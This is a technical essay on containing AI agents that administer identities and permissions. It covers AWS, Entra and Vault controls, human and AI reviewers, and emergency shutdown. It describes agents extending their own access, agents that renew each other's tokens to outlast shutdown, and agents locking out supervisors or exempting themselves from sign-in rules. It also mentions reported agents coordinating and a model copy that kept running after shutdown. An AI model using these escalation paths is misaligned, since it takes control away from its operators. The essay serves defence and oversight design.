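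Customers can write their own policy for the role, allowing only the actions they want the agent to take. They can also add explicit denials for secrets, logs, certificate issuing and the agent's own service. AWS may already keep all of these off its list, but a denial in the customer's account would still hold if AWS changed the list. It would also hold if the agent's refusals failed. AWS describes those refusals as guardrails that the agent enforces on its own operations, so they depend on the agent's software, while IAM enforces denials independently.

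An action's effects also last much longer than the credentials used to perform it. AWS suggests that the agent might recommend rolling back faulty code, among other fixes, and code changed under a single approval keeps running after the credentials expire, as with the nightly reporting function. A narrow session limits how many steps an agent can take, but one bad step may be enough to cause harm.

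An approval may also cover more than one exact operation. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of buttons an operator might see, but it does not define the broader option. If that option lets the agent repeat an operation or apply it to other resources, an operator who chooses it in a hurry could remove much of the protection. Human approval is a weak check even without the broader option.

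By December, AWS had renamed the product AWS Ops Agent. AWS's *Document history* describes mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and, from 20 November, expanded actions in outside services such as GitHub and GitLab. An AWS session policy has no effect inside GitHub. Many companies keep their AWS permissions as code in a repository, and an automated pipeline applies merged changes. An agent that could merge a change there might alter IAM through the pipeline's role, even though the agent's own role excludes IAM. The company has to set the limit in GitHub, for instance by denying the agent access to that repository.

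### Excluding the agent from its own access

AWS can leave identity services out of the DevOps Agent's policy because that agent repairs applications. An agent that administers identities needs a different limit, and the natural one is self-exclusion. The agent may administer every identity except its own, the one that renews its credentials, and any identity that can change either of those two.

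It is tempting to exclude only the agent's own account. Suppose a company has six identities:

| Identity | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Agent | Edit the policies of any identity that the company has not excluded |
| Renewer | Request Agent's tokens |
| Pipeline | Install software on the machine where Renewer runs |
| Backup | Restore Pipeline's settings |
| Staff | Edit every policy |
| Payroll | Pay salaries |

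If the company excludes only Agent, the agent can edit Renewer's trust policy, assume Renewer and request its own tokens. If the company also excludes Renewer, the agent can take control of Pipeline and install software that keeps requesting tokens after the operator has told Renewer to stop. If the company excludes Pipeline too, the agent can still go through Backup.

The backward search that found the top tier also finds the identities to exclude, if it starts from Agent and Renewer instead. It should ignore the agent's power to edit other identities, since the company is about to restrict that power. The first pass adds Pipeline and Staff, the second adds Backup, and the third adds nothing. Of the six identities, the agent may administer only Payroll. In a real company, the excluded set would be a much smaller share of the total, because most identities, like Payroll, would not turn up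 in the search.

The set of objects the agent cannot edit must also include the policy documents and groups that determine its access. In AWS, one policy document can apply to many roles, so an agent that cannot edit its own role might still change its permissions by editing a policy that role shares with a payroll role. If the agent belongs to a group, anyone who can edit the group's policy can change the agent's access. An agent may also have several identities, such as an agent identity and an agent user in Entra, and excluding only one leaves the others editable.

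The agent's own work can make even a complete list out of date. The agent is allowed to edit Payroll, so it could give Payroll permission to change Renewer. Payroll would then belong in the excluded set, but the agent would already have made the change. The company therefore needs to limit the other identities too. In AWS, it could write an SCP that denies changes to the excluded identities unless the caller is Staff. That denial would override Payroll's new permission. The agent must not be able to edit the SCP or assume Staff.

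Self-exclusion also does not guarantee that the agent's access ends. An agent that can create an access key for Payroll can use that key after its own token has expired, without changing its own access. To preserve renewal separation, the company has to let the agent change what other identities may do but not act as them. The agent could remove Payroll's unused permissions or repair a faulty policy, but it could not create keys it can read, set passwords it knows or edit trust policies. Another system could generate any new credential and deliver it directly to the program that needs it.

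All of this depends on the access system being able to tell the agent from the people around it. An agent that uses a developer's credentials normally looks like the developer. AWS now labels requests made through its managed MCP servers, so a policy can deny an action to an agent but allow it to the developer whose credentials the agent uses. However, an agent that can run commands on the developer's machine may be able to contact AWS directly, and those requests would carry no label. Giving each agent a separate identity, as in IAM for Agents, makes self-exclusion more reliable.

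### Two agents that administer each other

Self-exclusion leaves some identities without an automated administrator. A company might add a second agent to cover them. Agent A would administer everything except its excluded set, and Agent B would manage that set but not its own access. Neither could change its own permissions directly.

If A has full power over B, the arrangement fails even when B behaves correctly. A can edit B's trust policy, assume B's role, and use that role to restore its own access. The search for escalation paths finds this path in two passes, first adding B and then A's renewer. No step breaks a rule, because A never changes its own access while acting as A.

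Preventing each agent from acting as the other blocks this path, but the two may still be able to renew each other's access. Suppose agent A may ask the issuer to send a new token directly to agent B, and B may do the same for A. Neither agent can keep its access alone. But if the operator stops renewing both agents' tokens, each can request a new one for the other before the old one expires, and they can continue indefinitely. If the operator stops only one agent, the other can restore its access.

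Adding more agents lengthens the path but does not remove it. If every agent's access is controlled by another agent, and the number of agents is finite, then following the chain from any agent to its administrator, then to that agent's administrator, and so on, must eventually lead back to an agent already visited. The agents in that loop can keep one another running if they all take part. To break every loop, someone or something outside the group has to control the access of at least one agent in each.

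Two agents can still be safer than one, since an attacker has to mislead both. How much safer depends on how often they fail together:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has

Suppose a malicious log entry misleads each of two agents one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If the second agent is misled in half the cases where the first is, both fail one time in 200, or 50 times as often. Two copies of the same model reading the same logs are probably closer to the second case. A company can reduce the overlap by using different models and giving them different information, though an agent that checks another's work usually needs to see much of the same evidence.

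The agents might also cooperate without an attacker, as the agents at OpenAI did through their message board. Products increasingly give agents official ways to communicate. AWS's Ops Agent can now coordinate an investigation across several teams' separate workspaces, and AWS restricts each connection to the actions needed for coordination. Those restrictions limit what one agent can order another to do, but a false diagnosis alone could still mislead the agent that receives it.

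A safer division gives each agent only the power to disable the other. Neither could enable an account, request a token for the other or change its permissions, so even if both turned against the operator, they could not extend each other's access. A faulty agent could still shut down a healthy one, and staff would have to restart it. Staff would also have to administer both agents' excluded sets, which in the example means five identities rather than the whole company's.

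## Letting the agent propose access changes that others apply

An agent can help with access that it is not allowed to change. It can find a problem and draft a fix for someone else to approve and another program to apply. Businesses divided work this way long before AI, mainly to prevent fraud.

### Separation of duty

Clark and Wilson described this practice, called separation of duty, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). When a company buys something, different employees authorise the order, record the delivery and authorise the payment, so an employee who invents a supplier cannot also pay it. Separation of duty fails if the employees collude, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for each transaction to make collusion riskier.

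For an access change, the division has three steps:

1. The agent writes the exact change and submits it.
2. An approver accepts or rejects it.
3. A program with permission to make the change checks for the approval and applies it.

The search for escalation paths can test whether the division is real. If *S* is the set of identities that the agent can act as:

separation holds if nobody in *S* can approve, nobody in *S* can apply, and the change applied = the change approved

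Unless the applied change must match the approved one, an agent could win approval for one change and then substitute another. The AWS DevOps Agent separates proposing from applying less strictly, because it carries out each approved operation itself. Microsoft's Access Review Agent, which advises managers on whether employees still need their access, comes closer to full separation. According to Microsoft, the agent saves its recommendations under its own identity, while the final decision is recorded under the human reviewer's.

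### An agent that reviews sign-in rules

Conditional Access in Entra decides whether a sign-in may go ahead and on what terms, such as requiring a second proof of identity. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent checks every day for new users, applications and agent identities that no policy covers, and for policies it could merge. One of its standard suggestions is to block agents whose sign-ins look risky. The optimization agent normally has an agent identity too, so its proposals can affect its own access.

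A Conditional Access policy in Microsoft Entra can be on, off or in report-only mode. In report-only mode, Entra evaluates the policy at each sign-in but does not enforce it, according to Practical 365's *Need to Update Scripts that Manage Conditional Access Policies*. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven permissions for the agent. Ten only let it read, and the other, Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO, lets it create policies in report-only mode. An ordinary program that creates such policies needs Microsoft's much broader read-write permission, which also lets it edit policies and turn them on.

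Even the agent's narrow permission to create policies in report-only mode is off until an administrator turns it on, according to the settings text from June 2026. Earlier documentation had it on by default. While it is off, an administrator must approve each policy before it is created in report-only mode, and someone must still turn the policy on later.

This permission is well chosen because Entra enforces every policy that matches a sign-in, so a new policy can add a restriction but cannot cancel an existing one. At worst, the agent could prepare a policy that locks out its supervisors, and an administrator would have to turn it on. Edits to existing policies are more dangerous because they can exempt an account, or drop a condition when merging two policies. The agent can only suggest edits, which an administrator has to approve.

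Administrators can also give the agent written instructions. One of Microsoft's examples tells it to exclude a particular user from all policies. Anyone who can edit the instructions can therefore make the agent propose an exemption that looks to the approver like routine advice.

If a new policy covers all users, the agent can suggest introducing it in stages. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes five phases, from small, low-risk groups to larger ones. An administrator edits the plan, starts it and moves it from one phase to the next. If the policy blocks more than 10 percent of sign-ins, the rollout stops and the policy returns to report-only mode.

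The 10 percent limit catches clumsy policies that would keep ordinary staff from working. It would probably miss a policy aimed at the people who supervise an agent. If a phase has 2,000 sign-ins and the policy blocks three administrators once each, it has blocked 0.15 percent of sign-ins. An edit that exempts an agent blocks nobody, so this kind of limit could never detect it.

### Stopping the optimization agent

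Microsoft warns that nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started, and the warning still applies to agents with their own identity. It matters little here, because a run takes a few minutes and produces only suggestions or, at most, report-only policies. An agent that could edit live policies could do serious damage in that time.

Besides its daily run, the agent can run automatically when someone changes an enabled policy. It checks for such changes every five minutes, with a cooldown of several hours between these runs. An operator who edits a sign-in policy to contain the agent could therefore start another run, so it would be better to switch off this trigger first.

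Microsoft used to give a second warning, against setting up the agent with an account whose administrator privileges are only activated temporarily. At the time, the agent ran as the person who had turned it on, and failed if that person's privileges had lapsed. The warning no longer applies to new installations. EntraDiff's *Voice MFA custom greetings retire February 28* (2026), a January summary of documentation changes, records that agents turned on after 17 November 2025 do not use that person's identity. Older installations can switch to an agent identity but cannot switch back.

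When the agent ran as an administrator, that person had to keep renewing their access. This was a nuisance, but it also meant that the agent lost its access if they stopped. An agent with its own identity has standing permissions, so the operator has to act to stop it. The change is probably still worthwhile for an agent that only makes proposals, because its permissions are far narrower than the administrator's.

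Disabling agent identities across the whole organisation is a poor way to stop this agent. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that the agent might fail or might fall back to an ordinary application identity, which lacks the tracking and controls that apply to agents. Removing the agent is more reliable, although the policies it created or changed remain in force.

### Access changes through a deployment pipeline

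Companies that keep their permission policies in a code repository, a practice called infrastructure as code, can divide the work the same way. An agent edits a copy of a policy file and opens a pull request, a request for the repository's owners to accept the edit. Automated checks run, a reviewer approves, and a deployment pipeline applies the new policy using a role the agent does not have.

*When Your CI/CD Pipeline Becomes an Agent* describes an agent that proposes tighter versions of old policies. It can read logs and open pull requests but has no tool for applying policies, and it may propose only five changes per role each quarter. A malicious log entry could still lead it to propose full administrator rights, but the reviewer would have to approve the proposal.

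Reviewers see many proposals that widen access. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests for infrastructure code and found that 9.8 percent of those written by people broadened permissions, compared with 9.5 percent in one group of agent-written requests and 14.2 percent in another. At these rates, a reviewer cannot treat every broader permission as suspicious, so one that happens to help the agent would not stand out.

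Agents also edit the pipelines. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 8,031 pull requests by agents and found that 3.25 percent of the agents' changes were to pipeline configuration. Maintainers merged 67.77 percent of the requests that touched it, slightly less than the 71.80 percent for other requests. Most of these edits are presumably harmless, but they show that agents often have a way to change the pipeline.

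### When the agent can edit the approval

A pipeline's instructions are often stored in the same repository as the policies. An agent that can change those instructions without review could delete the step that waits for approval. Requiring review for every change may not be enough, because many pipelines test a proposed change before anyone approves it, and they follow the instructions in the proposed version. If those tests run under the powerful role, the agent can use that role without approval. The company should run the tests under a weak role and allow the powerful one only for code that a reviewer has merged.

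The list of reviewers may be in the repository too. GitHub can read it from a file in the branch that the change would be merged into, so an agent that wants a different reviewer needs approval for one edit to that file. It might get approval easily if the edit appears to replace someone who has left. Such lists often name a group, and if an agent that administers identities manages the group's members, it can add an account it controls without changing anything in the repository. GitHub will treat that account as an authorised reviewer.

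Staff can also approve changes through a ticket. Microsoft offers a preview integration that turns each of the optimization agent's suggestions into a change request in ServiceNow, a widely used system for tracking IT requests and changes. Staff approve or reject the request there. The agent monitors the request and can make the change automatically once it is approved. Microsoft says this benefits organisations with strict change controls because it leaves a record of every step.

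It also means that a value in a ServiceNow record can change who may sign in. Someone who can set that value, or edit the workflow that sets it, can make this change without a role in Entra. Under the clean source principle, ServiceNow's administrators then belong to the top tier, along with any agent that can approve change requests. Suppose a company has a service-desk agent that approves changes it considers low-risk. The optimization agent proposes an exemption, the service-desk agent approves it, and the exemption takes effect without a person having seen it, even though both agents worked as intended.

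ServiceNow's own rules on who may approve a change would normally prevent this, so the integration's safety depends on those rules and on who can edit them. A company should also find out which identity makes the change. None of the agent's eleven listed permissions allows it to edit a policy or turn one on, so the automatic step must rely on some other authority, which anyone who faked an approval would be using. For sign-in rules, it is safer to treat the ticket as a record and have an administrator apply the change in Entra.

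A ticket also has to stay tied to one exact change. Microsoft's change requests describe the type of policy, the users or groups affected and the reasons for the suggestion, so two different policies could fit the same description. A program can prevent one from being swapped for the other by computing a fingerprint of the full policy when the approver accepts it, then rejecting any policy with a different fingerprint.

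### How carefully people approve

All of this assumes that the approver reads the proposal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 people by showing them a dangerous command during coding sessions. Hyrax reports that 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, caught it. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

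Those people were clicking through prompts as they worked, and a reviewer who opens a change to a sign-in policy should be more attentive. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. This suggests that people read more closely when judging a whole proposal, though some of them may have just wanted a different plan.

Reviewers of complete code changes also become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between reviewers' first and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in those repositories fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have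 improved, which would justify some of the change, and the study did not measure code quality directly. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like habit than well-founded trust.

This gets worse as the agent proposes more changes. *When Your CI/CD Pipeline Becomes an Agent* estimates, from its author's experience, that one person can carefully review 10 to 15 such pull requests a week. If an agent examined 200 roles a week and proposed a change to each, the company would need 14 to 20 reviewers.

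*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. The reasoning is easy to check:

chance that a dangerous change gets through = 1 − (chance that someone reviews it × chance that the reviewer catches it)

Suppose a company sends every change to a reviewer, who has so many to read that they catch only 5 percent of the dangerous ones, and 95 percent get through. Suppose it instead sends the reviewer only the changes flagged by a filter, which picks out 80 percent of the dangerous changes and few others. If the reviewer, with less to read, catches 17 percent of the dangerous changes they receive, about 86 percent of all dangerous changes get through. Reviewing fewer changes works slightly better here, but both failure rates are far too high to protect sign-in rules.

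Time pressure can also make reviewers less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure affected how closely they checked an agent's work. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agents' pull requests took 3.24 times as long to merge when they changed infrastructure as well as application code. During an outage, when waiting can do harm, a reviewer has a strong reason to approve a permission change included in an urgent repair without checking it closely. Putting the permission change in its own pull request would let the rest of the repair go ahead.

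Approvers also depend on what the agent tells them. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits. That is reassuring about ordinary work, but a matching description can still omit the most important line. An agent misled by a planted log entry would also unknowingly pass on the false explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

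Besides a summary, Microsoft gives approvers a graph of the sign-ins a policy would affect and a view of the whole policy with the changes highlighted, as described in *Review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent*. However, according to EntraDiff's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), an administrator can approve a suggestion that came from a security alert without having permission to open the alert, and so has to trust the agent's account of the threat.

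### AI reviewers

A second model does not get tired. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well in long sessions. Other results are worse:

| Test of the same type of reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's earlier test on actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
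| Independent test on 128 ambiguous DevOps requests | 81% |

Resilient Cyber reports the 17 percent figure, along with Anthropic's warning that the reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the 81 percent figure and says that many risky changes got past the reviewer as file edits, which is how an agent that writes infrastructure as code does most of its work.

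The results differ so much largely because the tests measured different things. A command that destroys data looks dangerous to almost any reader. But whether an agent should lengthen a token's life or add someone to a group depends on what its employer wanted, which the text of the change may not reveal. Most access changes are ambiguous in this way, so the 81 percent figure is the more relevant warning, although it comes from a test built to be hard. A carefully worded description can also persuade AI reviewers to let known security flaws through, as *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) shows.

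Combining an AI reviewer with a person does not necessarily fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for instance by reading bank records. People who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of the out-of-scope ones. In another group, a model handled the safe actions and referred all the out-of-scope ones to the participants, who approved 46.1 percent of them.

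A third group wrote rules in advance that set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excesses they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked every excess they covered. The participants were lay people with fictional bank accounts, so the percentages may not carry over to identity administrators, but the difference between asking and forbidding probably does. A company that already knows an agent must not extend its own access should have a program reject such proposals rather than leave the decision to whoever is on duty.

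### What an approver needs to see

A program can reject a proposal only if it recognises what the proposal does, and for ambiguous cases a person still has to. Consider the Vault agent from earlier, which finds that a nightly job keeps losing access. Instead of changing the setting directly, it now opens a pull request:

| | In the agent's summary | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Lets the nightly job finish | The mount's maximum token life rises from 24 hours to 120 days |
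| Who gains | The nightly job | Every login on the mount, including the agent's |
| How long the agent could keep renewing its current token | Not mentioned | 24 hours from login now, 120 days afterwards |
| How to undo it | Restore the old setting | Restore it, then wait up to an hour for the agent's current token to expire |

The summary is accurate, and an approver who read only that would probably accept it. A program that the agent cannot edit should produce the last column from the live access system. Approval prompts that omit an action's effects are a known problem even for simple file operations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of 290 reported problems with agents' file handling involved approval prompts that did not show what a command would do.

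The same program can search for escalation paths with and without the change and compare the results. It should look for new paths from the agent to whatever renews its credentials, to the approvers, to the pipeline and to the ticket system. If a change names a group, the approver needs the names of its members, because "platform-reviewers" may contain an account that the agent created last week.

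Approvers need to check whether a change to a sign-in policy exempts the agent from a rule, and whether it blocks someone who could stop the agent. Microsoft notes that Conditional Access treats an agent identity and its agent user as separate types, so a policy for one does not cover the other. An approver who sees that a new rule covers the agent identity could wrongly assume that it also covers the agent user.

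A company can measure whether its approvers notice such things. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. A planted proposal might add the agent to the reviewers' group under the title "Update team membership". If reviewers catch all of 30 planted proposals, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, because a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit at roughly three divided by the number of trials. For the company to be reasonably sure that reviewers miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to catch 300 in a row.

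## Human control through a separate channel

Out-of-band control lets people stop or overrule an agent without relying on anything the agent can change. This matters when an agent has gained write access through a path nobody knew about, because it then no longer needs anyone's approval. Whoever has to stop it normally relies on the same logins, networks and tools as everyone else, and an agent that administers access can change many of these.

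### The dependency test

To check whether a stop procedure is out of band, an organisation can list everything the procedure needs, add everything those things depend on, and compare the result with what the agent can change:

control is out of band if {what the stop needs} ∩ {what the agent can change} = ∅

The backward search that found the top tier gives the first set if it starts from the stop procedure, and the forward search from the agent gives the second. Suppose a company expects an on-call engineer to receive an alert, sign in over the company network, get a manager's approval in the ticket system and disable the agent. An agent with broad power over identities could interfere at every step:

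| What the procedure needs | What the agent might do, on purpose or by mistake |
|---|---|
| The alert | Edit the alert rule or delete the logs behind it |
| The engineer's account | Disable it, or remove the phone registered for sign-in |
| The sign-in rules | Add a policy that blocks the engineer |
| The company network | Revoke the certificate on the engineer's laptop |
| The manager's approval | Remove the manager from the approvers' group |
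| A way to reach colleagues | Lock them out of the company's chat and phone directory |

Companies also fail this test without any agent. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, secures its own systems with its own products. It reported that its outage of 18 November 2025 took down Turnstile, a service that checks whether a visitor to a login page is human. In a later review, Cloudflare acknowledged that a network-wide outage could cut its engineers off from the tools they needed to fix it. Its emergency routes were open to only a few people and reached few tools, so it built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services.

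The main forms of out-of-band control differ in what they can stop. The times below are rough estimates, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

| Method | Who acts | What it can stop | Likely time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-glass account | An administrator with a hardware key from a safe | Any identity in that directory | 15 minutes to an hour | A sign-in rule blocks the account, or something has disabled it |
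| Quorum of key holders | Several people, each with part of a key | Any access through Vault | An hour or more | Too few holders respond, or Vault is down |
| Multi-party approval | A team of approvers | Only the operations the provider supports | Minutes to hours | The agent controls the approvers' accounts or email |
| Separate management account | A cloud administrator | The agent's actions in every ordinary account | Minutes | Someone steals a key to the management account |
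| Cutting compute or network | Whoever runs the machines | The running program | Seconds to minutes | Copies, queued jobs and stray credentials keep working |

### Break-glass accounts

A break-glass account is an emergency administrator account that staff keep separate from everyday access. Microsoft recommends at least two for Entra, each with the Global Administrator role permanently active. They should not depend on the company's own login servers. Each should use a different sign-in method from the everyday administrator accounts, preferably a hardware key. Staff should store the keys in fireproof safes in separate places.

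Most of the emergencies Microsoft describes are ordinary, such as a phone network failure that stops administrators from receiving sign-in codes. A company can also lock itself out through strict security settings. It may require administrators to get approval to activate their roles before each use. If it names no approvers, administrators whose roles are already active become the approvers by default, so when none are active, nobody can approve a request.

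An agent with enough permissions in Entra could disable an emergency account or remove its role, even if the hardware key that opens the account is locked in a safe. The agent might do this as part of its job, because an account with permanent top-level rights, no named owner and no use for months looks like one that an access-cleanup agent should remove. Microsoft warns that the credentials for these accounts must not fall within the scope of automated cleanup.

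An agent that edits sign-in rules is especially dangerous because it could block the emergency accounts. Microsoft advises companies to put these accounts in a dedicated group and exclude that group from every Conditional Access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. An agent could omit the exclusion from a new policy, and nobody would notice until an emergency. If it can edit the group, it could also remove the emergency accounts, or add its own account to escape the same policies.

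In a sample instruction, Microsoft tells its Conditional Access Optimization Agent to exclude the "Break Glass" group from any policy that requires multifactor authentication. The instruction is useful, but a model can fail to follow it, so the agent's restriction to report-only policies is the stronger protection. For an agent with more power, a separate program should reject any policy without the exclusion, and only top-tier staff should be able to edit the group.

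### A quorum of key holders

Vault can return control to people even when no administrator can log in. It splits a key among several holders, and a fixed number of them, the quorum, can together create a root token. HashiCorp's *Regenerate a Vault root token* describes the procedure:

1. Someone starts the operation and receives a one-time password and a number that identifies the operation.
2. That person sends the number to the key holders.
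3. Each holder enters the number and their share of the key.
4. Once enough holders have done so, Vault gives the last one an encoded root token.
5. The one-time password decodes the token.

Neither the person who started the operation nor the last key holder can use the root token without the other. HashiCorp recommends that several people watch the screen while a root token exists, and that they revoke it as soon as the work is done.

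The key is split with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It lets any *k* of *n* holders recover a secret while *k* − 1 learn nothing about it. With *k* = 3, the secret *s* becomes the starting value of a curve whose other two coefficients are random:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Each holder receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and so the secret, but any number of curves pass through two. The arithmetic works like a clock, here with 17 numbers, so that 16 + 1 = 0. Suppose the secret is 6 and the random coefficients are *a* = 5 and *b* = 1:

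| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with a fixed formula:

*s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 36 − 9 + 13 = 40 = 6 on the 17-number clock

Together, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that *s* = 10 + *f*(3). *f*(3) could be any of the 17 numbers, and each gives a different secret. Their two shares don't make any secret more likely than it was before, so a faster computer would not help them. For other values of *k*, the curve has *k* − 1 random coefficients.

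A higher quorum makes collusion harder but slows emergency response. If each of five holders has an 80 percent chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others, at least three respond in that time 94 percent of the time, and at least four only 74 percent. The holders can later change the quorum and the number of holders, as in an example in HashiCorp's *operator rekey* that moves to nine of fifteen.

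According to HashiCorp's *Generate root tokens using unseal keys*, holders of the unseal keys can generate a root token without logging in to Vault, but Vault must be running and unsealed, meaning that it can decrypt its data. An agent therefore cannot stop them by rewriting every login method and policy, but it can if it controls the server.

Many companies let Vault unseal itself at startup with a key from a hardware module or cloud service. The holders then have recovery keys, which can authorise operations but cannot decrypt Vault's root key, as the hardware maker Futurex points out. If the agent disables the outside key and Vault restarts, the holders cannot unseal it. The quorum also fails the dependency test if the holders keep their shares in a password manager that the agent administers.

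The lack of a login also has a drawback. According to a design note from OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, anyone who can reach the server can start replacing the key shares, though only a quorum can finish. Vault 1.20 fixed a related weakness by requiring anyone who cancels the operation to supply its number. An agent on the same network might be able to interfere with the key holders without holding a share.

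### Approval teams and management accounts

AWS offers a service that requires a team to approve a sensitive operation before it goes ahead. Its use for controlling agents is limited. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few supported operations, which concern access to protected backups and the root certificates for payment keys, and none of them disables an identity. AWS also says that the service may not suit operations that must happen immediately.

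The service is more useful for recovery. If an agent has damaged a company's main account, approvers can open protected backups from another account. The service depends on IAM Identity Center, the AWS directory that lists the company's staff. Since May 2026, approvers for these backups have had to enter a code that AWS emails to their address in that directory (AWS, 2026). This makes it harder to approve a request with a stolen password, but an agent that can edit the directory might redirect the code, and one that can delete users could leave the team with too few approvers. AWS recommends managing the approval team in a second organisation, which solves both problems if the agent has no access there.

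The management account of an AWS organisation is a better place from which to stop an agent. A service control policy (SCP) set there can deny every action to the agent's roles, but the company has to prepare it in advance. AWS's *Revoke user access* procedure, written for human users, assumes that a deny-all policy is already in place, and AWS recommends automating the steps.

This control fails if someone else gets into the management account, which SCPs do not restrict. Wiz's *From stolen cloud key to persistence-as-a-service* (2025) summarises an incident that began with a leaked long-term key to one such account. Intruders used the key from five internet addresses over 150 minutes and disconnected several AWS services from the organisation, including the one that analyses policies. Datadog Security Labs investigated but could not tell why they disconnected the services. A company that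 relies on this account should keep agents and long-term keys out of it.

### Cutting off the machine

Shutting down the agent's computer or blocking its network connection does not depend on the identity system, so it works even when the agent controls that system. The person doing this must reach the machine or the firewall through an account the agent does not administer. A company that rents its agent from a vendor often has no access to the machine and has to block the agent from the company's own systems instead.

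Killing an agent's process stops it from making decisions, but the access it created still works. OpenAI found another copy of its model running six days after shutting down the known ones. Stopping an agent abruptly may also leave a job half done. If the agent has changed a database password but not yet put the new one in the secret store, the programs that use the database will fail.

### Why the order matters

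To stop an agent that administers access, staff should first block it from changing identities, policies and keys, then revoke its credentials, then search for whatever it created or changed. The order matters because staff can rarely identify every credential the agent has and revoke them all at once.

Suppose an agent works through two AWS roles, Diagnose and Repair, and can create keys for other users. At 14:00, staff decide to stop it. Each change they make takes two minutes to apply everywhere.

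| Time | Halting changes first | Revoking credentials first |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Staff deny both roles any change to identities, policies or keys | Staff revoke Diagnose's sessions, because the alert named that role |
| 14:05 | The agent tries to create a key for another user, and AWS refuses | The agent creates the key through Repair |
| 14:10 | Staff revoke both roles' sessions | Staff revoke Repair's sessions |
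| 14:12 | The agent's last access ends | The agent still has the key |
| 17:00 | The search finds nothing new | The search finds the key, and staff disable it |
| 17:02 | | The agent's last access ends |
| Residual access time | 12 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |

The agent in the second column may have been looking for another way to finish its task after one role stopped working, not trying to escape. If the search had missed the key, residual access time would have had no limit. The search is still necessary in the first column, because the agent could have made a key in the two minutes before the denial took effect, or a month earlier. But once the denial is in force, the agent can't add to what the search has to find.

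At 14:00, staff could also deny both roles every action, which would cut the 12 minutes to two. Starting with a narrower denial makes sense because other programs may share the roles.

Where staff place the denial matters as much as when they place it. The button for revoking sessions in AWS attaches a denial to the role, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The denial covers sessions that began before someone pressed the button or within about 30 seconds afterward. Anyone who assumes the role later gets a working session, so an agent can return if it has a second identity that is allowed to assume the role. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* adds that an identity with the right permissions could in theory reverse such a change in the few seconds before it takes effect. A service control policy (SCP) from the management account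 avoids both problems because it also covers new sessions and the agent cannot edit it.

In the emergency procedure for Entra that Microsoft documented in June 2026, an administrator disables the account before revoking its sessions. Otherwise, the user could sign in again between the two steps. For agents, a company can disable one identity or use a Conditional Access policy to block them all, including new ones. Microsoft notes that this policy does not prevent anyone from creating agent identities, so those created during the block could start working when someone lifts it. Administrators can look for agent identities on a blueprint's management page, which, according to Microsoft, shows every identity made from that blueprint and a log of administrative changes.

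Some Entra tokens end early when a service receives notice that an administrator has revoked them. For programs, this works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, and not for the managed identities that many Azure programs use, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Tokens in sessions that support early revocation can last up to 28 hours instead of one, because Microsoft relies on events to end them, whereas a lease relies on expiry. If nobody revoked a token, perhaps because the agent had locked out the person who would have ordered it, access could continue for more than a day.

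### Terry Childs and the San Francisco network

In July 2008 San Francisco lost control of its computer network to the engineer who ran it, Terry Childs. The California Court of Appeal sets out the facts in *P. v. Childs* (2013). Childs was the principal engineer of the city's FiberWAN network, which connected more than 65 city departments. Other engineers had the passwords at first, but from the spring of 2007 only Childs did. His supervisor knew this but put off confronting him, because the supervisor was under pressure to finish the network and feared that Childs would work less if challenged. The supervisor also believed that a password recovery feature would let a new administrator in if needed.

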